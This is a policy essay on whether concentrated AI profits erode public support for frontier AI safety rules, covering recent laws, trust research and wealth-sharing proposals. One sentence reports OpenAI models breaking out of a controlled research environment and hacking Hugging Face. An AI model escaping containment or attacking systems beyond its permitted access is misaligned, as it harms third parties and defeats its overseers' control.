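# Do Concentrated Gains from AI Weaken Public Support for AI Safety Rules?

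## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Only a few firms build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because training each one takes an enormous amount of computing power. Those firms, the companies that sell them chips, and the investors who own shares in both may end up with most of the money that AI makes. The same systems could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping the control of the people who run them, and several governments have started to write rules to prevent such harm. Some people worry that if the public comes to see AI as a way of enriching a few, voters may stop trusting the officials and experts who write the rules, and the rules may lose the support they need.

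The question is whether concentrated gains from AI weaken public support for safety rules. *Concentrated gains* are profits, share value and high pay from AI that go mostly to a few firms, their owners and their staff. *Safety rules* are binding rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They include required testing, outside evaluators, incident reports and the power to stop a release.

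The answer is not obvious, because people who resent how AI's proceeds are shared can blame different targets. Some will blame the companies and want the government to restrain them, which should help safety rules. Others will decide that officials and scientists are on the companies' side, and will see a new rule as another favour to insiders. The same event can produce both reactions. In May 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed an AI safety bill. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsed the bill and published a matching voluntary governance framework on the day of the vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Some voters might conclude that a powerful company had been forced to accept limits, while others might conclude that any limits the company likes must be weak. Populism, which sets a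 good "people" against a corrupt "elite", is compatible with either reading, since it exists on the left and the right and its elite can consist of technology executives, civil servants or professors.

Anger could also produce bad rules. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts a growing backlash unless governments share AI's returns beyond "a handful of technology companies and their investors". A backlash is organised opposition or lost votes traceable to a policy or an economic change. McGuire expects that the longer legislators wait, the more likely they are to respond to a crisis with hasty rules that protect people poorly and still damage the industry.

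### Five links

The worry breaks down into five claims, each resting on the one before:

1. A few firms, their owners and their staff take most of the gains from AI.
2. People see this and think it unfair.
3. The sense of unfairness lowers their institutional trust, the belief that a body such as a government, regulator or scientific agency is competent and acts in the public's interest.
4. People with less trust give less support to safety rules.
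5. The lost support changes what legislatures enact, or what they keep.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If the gains spread widely, people have little to resent. If people lose trust in regulators but still want someone to inspect AI companies, the rules keep public support. And legislators may pass or block a bill for reasons that have little to do with what most voters think of it.

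The five claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If, for illustration, each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Effects can also shrink along the chain. Suppose news of AI fortunes cuts the share of voters who trust regulators from 50% to 40%, a fall of 10 percentage points. If one in five of the people who lost trust also stop supporting a safety rule, support for the rule falls by 2 points. Legislators might not notice a drop from 80% to 78%, but a drop from 51% to 49% would end the rule's majority support.

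People judge fairness in two ways, and the difference affects whether a sense of unfairness leads to distrust. *Distributive fairness* is whether they think the costs and benefits of a policy or technology are justly shared. *Procedural fairness* is whether they think a decision was made honestly, by the same rules for everyone, and with a hearing for those affected. Someone who thinks the gains from AI are badly shared can still think the regulator is honest, and would probably distrust it only if they believed that officials allowed the unfairness or profited from it. Researchers can test a step like this with a *survey experiment*, in which random groups read different texts, so that any difference in their answers can be attributed to the text.

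### Who gains so far

Profits from AI are clearly concentrated. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, earned about $4 billion in its financial year to January 2023 and about $73 billion in the year to January 2025, and its profits have kept rising. Share ownership is also concentrated. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own more than four-fifths of the shares that households hold, so a boom in technology shares adds little to the wealth of most families.

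Unrealized gains can also disappear. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the US midterm elections of November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the fall to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. Profits also don't capture everything that AI is worth to people, since many use it free or cheaply.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched Danish workers' answers about chatbot use to official records of their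 pay and hours, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on either. Both results can be true, since firms may leave existing staff alone and hire fewer beginners. Both studies rest on data from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

Forecasts also differ. McGuire quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "whole categories of jobs" will disappear, but treats it as unclear whether the losses will stay within some entry-level roles or spread across most work. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, expect AI to divide workers from one another as well as from owners, raising pay for those whose skills complement it and exposing others, including highly skilled professionals, to displacement. Voters' beliefs may differ from the figures, and the remaining claims in the chain depend on those beliefs.

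### The safety rules of late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Its AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Makers of the most advanced models must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks, and the Commission describes fines and model withdrawals as tools for cases where those talks fall short.

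In July 2026 the EU also postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Duties for many of these uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Ordinary workers are more likely to notice this delay than anything the Act does about biological weapons.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but California enacted a state law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. These laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and not punish employees who raise concerns. Illinois's tests for catastrophic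 risk include a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, Crowell & Moring describe them as in effect a national framework.

In Congress the most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three layers:

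- Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to keep a government-licensed verifier with access to their records at any time.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally and then for 90 days at a time.

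Under the verifier's benchmark, a developer's precautions would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, whether those benefits went to the developer's shareholders or to everyone else. Someone who thinks that the public bears the risk while investors collect the benefits therefore has a reason to reject that trade-off even when the total expected benefits outweigh the risk.

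The bill also provides for *preemption*, in which a national law or order blocks state or local rules on the same subject. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state penalties below with those in an earlier draft of the federal bill.

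| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office can request access to a model | Fine of up to 3% of global turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | No required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No required audit | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
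| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Proposed | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest firms | Emergency suspension of a model; up to $10 million per violation per day |

A June 2026 executive order created a separate White House scheme that lets developers share models with the government before release. The scheme is voluntary, so it falls outside the definition of a safety rule. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that California Governor Gavin Newsom has told state authorities to draw up further proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models.

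### Four kinds of trust

These rules ask the public to believe different people, and unequal gains need not damage every kind of trust equally.

Trust in AI companies affects whether people think rules are necessary. Some rules also depend on that trust, because a law that lets a developer write its own safety framework relies on the developer to write an honest one. If AI fortunes damage only trust in AI companies, the most likely result is more demand for rules, and for outside auditors in particular.

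Any binding rule relies on trust in government, meaning elected politicians and the state in general. A voter who expects Congress to legislate for its donors has reason to doubt a federal AI law, whatever it contains. The same voter may trust their state legislature more, so distrust of the federal government can lead to support for state rules.

Regulators are the bodies that would apply the rules: the AI Office in Brussels, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, and an Under Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act. These offices are so new that few people can have a settled view of them. Until a decision makes one of them famous, people's opinion of it will probably follow their view of government. Procedure could also strongly affect that opinion. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that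 in August 2026 the White House described its voluntary review scheme to a handful of technology companies without publishing the specifics, and campaign groups wrote to demand them. A regulator that briefs companies but not the public gives people a reason to distrust it that is unrelated to who gains financially from AI.

Scientists matter because ordinary people cannot observe the risk of losing control of AI for themselves. They have to rely on researchers, many of whom work for the companies that profit from AI. Rule-makers have noticed the problem. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to hold a financial interest in each other, the EU has set up a panel of 60 independent experts, and the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

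### From an opinion to a law

People can support a rule in a poll without doing anything to get it passed. Sacchi and Buzzelli report a survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, from 2024 and 2025, in which a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. One of those countries was the United States, which still has no such authority. An opinion affects legislation when people vote on it, give money, write to their representatives or join a campaign, and few Americans have yet done so over AI. McGuire notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the issues most important to voters, and Smith notes that it was rarely the headline issue of the 2026 campaign. In mid-September, when Congress had several bipartisan bills before it, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before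 the election essentially gone.

So the support that counts comes from the *safety coalition*, the voters, politicians, experts, campaign groups and firms whose combined backing is needed to pass safety rules and keep them. In late 2026 it includes politicians from both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed Senate leaders for a vote on a joint bill. The coalition also includes researchers who have left the companies, and campaign groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Some of the firms with most to gain from AI belong to it too, at least for some rules. Besides OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois, the head of Anthropic has called for the industry to slow the pace of development.

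The coalition can break without any change in public trust. When Obernolte and Trahan published an early draft of their bill in June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state AI laws, according to Roll Call (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The two sponsors kept a preemption clause in the bill they introduced in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the new version an improvement that still needed "critical changes".

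## The argument that unequal gains weaken support for safety rules

Some of the people calling for AI safety rules are making fortunes from AI, and voters who resent those fortunes may stop listening to them. This is much of the reason to worry that unequal gains will weaken support for the rules. Two prominent warnings come from Chris McGuire, who works on technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Neither quite argues that concentrated gains will weaken support for safety rules.

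### What McGuire and Amodei predict

McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. If AI's returns go unshared, McGuire foresees a backlash that grows until it "overwhelms any effort to maintain a permissive innovation environment". A permissive environment is one in which companies can build and release AI under few legal limits, so McGuire is predicting more restriction. McGuire also wants some restriction, and thinks the government should be able to test advanced models before release, as it does with drugs. McGuire worries that hasty rules would be badly written, but badly written rules can still be popular. McGuire does call unsafe AI and extreme wealth concentration interrelated problems, but links them through competition with China, arguing that a secure American lead would leave room both to regulate AI and to share its benefits.

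In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even as economic growth speeds up. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of American GDP and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share, and he thinks AI could create personal fortunes well into the trillions. Amodei therefore calls for progressive taxation and tells other billionaires that it is in their interest, because if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

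Amodei's remark about a mob concerns tax law. He comes closer to arguing that unequal gains weaken support for safety rules near the end of the essay, where he fears that job losses and concentrated wealth may force society to face AI's other dangers "in an environment of public anger and perhaps even civil unrest". Those dangers include biological weapons and AI systems that act against human interests, so here inequality does hinder safety, though he doesn't explain how. Elsewhere he is more hopeful about the same anger. He thinks the backlash "could be a corrective" if it stopped focusing on side issues such as the water that data centres use, and in a footnote he writes that it gives him hope of a consensus on addressing risks.

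Amodei made both points again in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should" and warned that it could descend into "formless anger and violence".

McGuire and Amodei both predict that public anger will lead to poor policy. But anger would reduce support for safety rules only if something turned people against the rules themselves or against those who propose and apply them, which could happen in three ways.

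### Distrust that spreads to every expert

The public depends on experts to judge AI's dangers. People who feel cheated by the economy may decide that outside evaluators, regulators and professors on the news belong to the group that cheated them, and discount what they report.

In a post on *Artificial Debates*, a blog about AI and social science, an author who comes from Hungary and has seen populism there expects some opportunistic political force to build a professional movement out of anti-AI feeling and demand a ban instead of careful regulation. The author argues that simple slogans spread more easily than moderate ones, and that many voters are already alarmed and lack only a leader. The author also argues that nobody ever made the public case for AI because its backers tried to influence only decision makers, so they have no good answer when a populist asks why anyone is building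 a technology that its own makers call dangerous. Anyone who defends AI can then be dismissed as paid by the companies, or as "a useful idiot".

That prediction is about people who defend AI, and safety experts usually criticize it. But any testing regime needs someone to announce that a model has passed. To an anti-AI movement, an evaluator who clears a model will sound like a company spokesman, while one who wants to block a model has little to fear. This distrust should therefore do the most damage to rules that rely on case-by-case judgement, such as the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers, and little damage to a flat ban. Whether that makes AI less safe depends partly on whether a ban would last. The post cites Prohibition as a precedent, and the United States repealed it after thirteen years.

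Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested something like a remedy in an October 2025 speech to AI insiders, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He observed that AI policy was turning from a conversation among elites into a public one. He urged his audience to spend less time explaining cyberweapons and self-improving AI, and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. In this report's terms, he was asking for procedural fairness, since people who have been heard have less reason to see experts as a closed group. However, he thought a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and did not expect the public to weaken safety policy.

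### Warnings from people who profit

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people selling it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called Amodei's January essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and a call to action. Kahn argued that a reputation for safety sells because business customers like reliable and controllable models, and that what Amodei thinks humanity needs is also what sets Anthropic's products apart. He didn't accuse Amodei of insincerity.

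Vlad Tenev, head of the share-trading app Robinhood, was harsher. According to Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, Tenev replied that Amodei feared the wrong apocalypse and that the real danger was economic power concentrating among AI's backers in Silicon Valley. Hoffman agreed about the wealth but noted that Tenev had an interest too, because Robinhood would benefit if ordinary investors could buy shares in AI startups. Few people in this debate look disinterested to listeners who consider who profits.

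A voter who suspects an expert's motives has less reason to believe the expert's warning, even if she doesn't think the expert is lying. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. She believes that an expert would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were harmless. When the warning comes, she should raise her estimate to 69%. Now suppose she believes that the expert would warn about a harmless model 70% of the time, because warnings impress investors or hamper rivals. The same warning should then raise her estimate only to 24%, because it would probably have come even if the model were harmless.

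The suspected motive is large enough. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). But the discount applies only to warnings from people with such a stake, and voters also hear about AI's dangers from university researchers and people who have left the companies. Incidents can persuade people without any expert's help. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

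In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was fuelling the public's hostility to AI. If Baker was right, people had believed Amodei's warnings, which is awkward for this version of the argument. Amodei rejected the charge and blamed "a crisis of trust", adding that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. On his account the companies' promises have lost credibility, but their warnings may not have.

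### Rules that look like protection for incumbents

A company can also profit from a rule. *Regulatory capture* is the use of regulation to serve an industry, or a few firms in it, at the public's expense. A large firm can afford lawyers, auditors and testing staff that a small one can't, so it may welcome a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic on 14 October 2025, replying to a post by Clark. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The accusation combines two suspicions, that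 the warnings are exaggerated and that the resulting laws are used against competitors.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts every company with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He had anticipated the accusation when Anthropic backed the bill, saying that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", as KQED reported.

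The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, but a weaker one for what Amodei has proposed since. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing by outside bodies of any model above a threshold of computing power, and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. In August, replying to criticism Baker had made on a podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wanted to leave room for models that anyone can download and run. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, responded that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for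 China.

Kahn sided mostly with Amodei and made a comparison with restaurants. Big chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and most people would rather have the rules than not. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, which already has only a handful of competitors.

The charge's effect on public support depends on how plausible it sounds, and concentrated gains make it sound more plausible. In the same podcast discussion in August 2026, Baker claimed second-hand that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". A voter who already thinks a few firms are taking everything may find such a story easy to believe. Still, the charge doesn't depend on inequality. Sacks complained about competition and the pace of American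 technology, and someone with no objection to AI fortunes could fully agree with him. This is a dispute about procedural fairness, and payments to the public would not settle it.

### Proposals to share the gains

If resentment of AI fortunes does endanger safety rules, tax and welfare policy becomes part of safety policy. AI executives have made a similar case based on their own interests. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) described Silicon Valley's plans as attempts to defuse a populist revolt against the billionaires' wealth.

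Amodei's own plan grows with the damage. He would begin with better data on job losses, then add incentives for employers to keep staff and *wage insurance*, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or by a higher capital gains tax. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside his essay, the company set out separate measures for three levels of unemployment:

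- At about 5%, training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies.
- At about 10%, expanded unemployment insurance, with extra support for the hardest-hit sectors and for basic needs.
- At unprecedented levels, new taxes and possibly basic income, publicly owned funds or other ways of sharing company equity.

Anthropic said it was willing to help pay for these measures and committed $350 million, less than a thousandth of its May valuation, to policy research and a fellowship programme.

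In April 2026, OpenAI published a set of ideas that included a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI-driven growth and give every citizen a stake. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that wealth will flow to those who "own the robots" as labour loses value, so more people need to be owners. The company also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called these suggestions "intentionally early and exploratory". In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government…*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was floating a more specific offer, in which leading AI firms would hand 5% of their equity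 to US sovereign funds.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public stake ten times the size of Altman's 5%. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI companies built their models out of humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore own part of the result. The bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That is consistent with the size of the fund, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.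 On the same assumptions, Altman's 5% stake would pay each person about $100.

The bill had no official cosponsors in June (Fortune, 2026), but public ownership has some support on the right. According to a separate Fortune (2026) article, President Trump has suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies and predicted that giving something back to the public would make it "very popular".

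A public stake could work against safety rules, however. If Americans owned half of the AI industry through a $7 trillion fund, and the suspension of a dangerous model cut share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Voters and officials would both have a reason to hope that the regulator did not act. Sanders's bill would partly address this by creating a seven-member commission that could use the public's voting shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the plan depends on the trust in government that, according to the argument, people would lose.

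A suspicious public can also see the companies' offers to share their gains as another self-serving tactic. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A company's offer of a dividend gives people who accept that reading no reason to think better of a safety rule the company backs.

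### What the argument assumes

The argument requires resentment of AI companies to carry over to the officials and evaluators who would restrain them. McGuire cites polls showing that Americans dislike AI, but these don't show that the dislike comes from how AI's returns are shared, or that it extends to regulators. *Artificial Debates* has more evidence on fairness, including a British survey in which 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, so people can evidently hold both opinions.

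The argument also requires distrust to reduce support for rules, rather than change which rules people want. Amodei's main historical case, the Gilded Age, fits this step awkwardly. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890 and a national food and drug law in 1906, while the extreme fortunes of the late nineteenth-century United States were still growing or fresh in memory. Amodei uses the period to measure wealth and to praise its industrialists' philanthropy, but he gives no example of public anger weakening a safety law.

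Finally, the argument requires that the size of the gains drives the loss of trust. If voters distrust AI regulation because companies helped write it, the remedy is an open process and independent testers, and a wealth fund would do little. In their proposals, the companies, Sanders and Trump all assume that sharing money would change how people feel about AI, but none gives evidence that it would make anyone more willing to accept a safety rule. Climate policy provides a test of that idea, because several governments have paid households to accept a carbon price.

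## The argument that resentment of AI companies strengthens support for safety rules

If most voters who resent AI fortunes want the companies monitored, concentrated gains increase support for safety rules. People who would never read a technical paper on loss of control may still support audits and letting regulators stop releases, because those rules restrain companies they dislike. Even people with little trust in the government may support the rules if they trust the companies less.

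Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made a prediction like this in his 2023 book *Techlash*. He expected fast innovation and highly concentrated wealth to bring public demands for oversight, as in the early twentieth century, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). Brookings describes a similar cycle for cars, television and the internet, in which promoters promise wide benefits, problems pile up and the public calls for intervention. The internet is a weak example for the United States because Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by the spring of 2026.

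### The case for a broad alliance

In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race, held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates need a much broader base and should join forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, data centres and what chatbots do to children. Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing coalition work at the campaign group Humans First, sees those grievances as symptoms of "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", and says safety advocates have been worrying about the same people for different reasons. He argues, mostly on practical grounds, that the industry will always have more money, so safety advocates need allies who can bring in large numbers of people, and that the people AI has already hurt will fight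 hardest.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about preventing extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. That is a good reason to seek allies, but it also suggests that safety would get less attention than the allies' other concerns. Sherman's career shows another drawback. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

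Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, proposes an "unlikely coalition" based on shared stakes. Tran thinks that people who fear catastrophe and people who think such fears distract from fraud, bias and monopoly have blocked each other, which has benefited those who want no rules. Both groups distrust concentrated corporate power, as do labour-minded Democrats and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, who helped to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. But Tran's next goal for the coalition is to break up the industry, separating cloud providers from both chipmakers and model developers. Even if the coalition achieved this, safety testing might not change.

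Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard, who study how voters react to corporate scandals, offer evidence that resentment comes in two forms. In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper describes their survey of 36,000 people in four countries. One set of populist beliefs is that the economy is unfair, the system is rigged, and elites don't understand ordinary problems. People who hold these beliefs dislike billionaires and large corporations but have little against small businesses. The other set is that politics has failed, it doesn't matter who wins elections, the mainstream media lie, and a small secretive group runs the world. The economic beliefs should strengthen support for safety rules, but the political ones could turn people against any regulator, and Culpepper adds that the same voter often holds both.

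### Why people who distrust officials still ask them for rules

It may seem odd that someone who thinks the government corrupt would want it to do more. Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 economics paper, set out to explain why people in badly governed countries so often do. Their model has four steps:

1. Each person grows up honest or dishonest.
2. Each person learns how much they could earn in business, an amount anywhere between 0 and 1. A dishonest person's business also does harm worth *e* to the rest of society, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. The model sets *e* above 1, so every dishonest business does more harm than good.
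3. People vote on whether starting a business should require a permit.
4. If they vote yes, ordinary people serve as the officials. They can't tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. An honest official fears the harm and refuses everybody. A dishonest official sells permits, and only dishonest applicants will pay.

A higher bribe earns the official more from each applicant but drives more applicants away. A bribe of *b* attracts the share 1 − *b* of dishonest applicants, so the official's takings are proportional to *b*(1 − *b*) and peak when *b* is ½. Only applicants who could earn more than ½ will pay that, and they earn ¾ on average.

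Now let *u* be the share of people who are dishonest. Without permits everyone goes into business, and society gains ½ − *ue*, leaving aside a very small bonus that the model gives to honesty. With permits, a business opens only when a dishonest applicant meets a dishonest official and can afford the bribe, which gives (*u*²/2)(¾ − *e*). If each dishonest business does harm worth 2, the results are:

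| Share of people who are dishonest | Result without permits | Result with permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Permits become the better choice once about 27% of people are dishonest. In the bottom row, every official takes bribes, but the public is still right to want permits because the price of the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. Aghion and colleagues sum up this reasoning as "Government is bad, but business is worse." Closing all the harmful businesses would score 0, which is better still, so people in a dishonest society want even more control than they have.

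The permits then keep trust low. An honest person earns nothing from business under a permit system, because honest officials refuse everyone and honest applicants won't bribe dishonest officials. A dishonest person expects to earn *u*/8 from business and *u*/4 from taking bribes. Each new generation therefore has a reason to learn dishonesty, and people have good reason to keep distrusting each other. Without permits, dishonesty earns nothing extra, so the small bonus leads people to choose honesty. Two outcomes are stable, one with honest people and no permits and one with dishonest people and heavy regulation. If a few people in a dishonest country become honest, the rest still vote for permits, and the honest few would do better by taking bribes.

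The first half of this reasoning carries over well to AI. A voter can expect a new AI regulator to do companies favours and still prefer it to no regulator. But the comparison fails on which businesses a corrupt regulator would stop. In the model, bribes deter the least profitable firms, which do as much harm as the others. In advanced AI, the richest companies build the most powerful systems, so a corruptible regulator would deter the small firms and let through the ones that people fear. Voters who see this have less reason to choose a weak regulator over none. Their concern is close to the complaint about regulatory capture that David Sacks made against Anthropic.

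### What the data show

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and measured distrust with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful". Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business legally, and about a tenth of the variation in how rigid employment law is. The correlation remains after adjusting for income, education and population, but it disappears among poor countries.

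Their results for individuals are more directly relevant. People with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for more government responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were nearly 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy can be preferable. People who distrusted the government were about 3 points more likely to say so. That gap is small, but the worry about AI requires the opposite, that people who distrust the government are less supportive of state control.

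The claim that regulation lowers trust has weaker support. Aghion and colleagues tested it by studying what happened when communist states gave up control of their economies. Distrust of civil servants rose over 12 points more in those countries than in richer democracies. The researchers took this as confirmation, because their model implies that freeing business in a low-trust society makes corruption worse. But trust fell as the state gave up control, so the result is little evidence of whether new safety rules would reduce trust.

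Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, pointed out that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust both officials and companies. They measured support for intervention with questions about state ownership, competition and the government's responsibility for people's welfare, answered by more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008. They concluded that general distrust goes with support for intervention only if distrustful people have less confidence in companies than in the state. By this logic, the financial crisis would have raised demand for regulation only if trust in the state fell no further than trust in companies.

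Maria and Tom are hypothetical voters who distrust strangers and have little trust in the state or big companies. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust), Maria rates the state 0.3 and big companies 0.1, while Tom's ratings are the reverse. Pitlik and Kouba estimate that, among people who distrust strangers, each full point by which trust in the state exceeds trust in companies adds 0.051 to support for intervention, which is also measured from 0 to 1. Maria's gap of 0.2 therefore raises her support by 0.01, and Tom's gap of −0.2 lowers his by the same amount.

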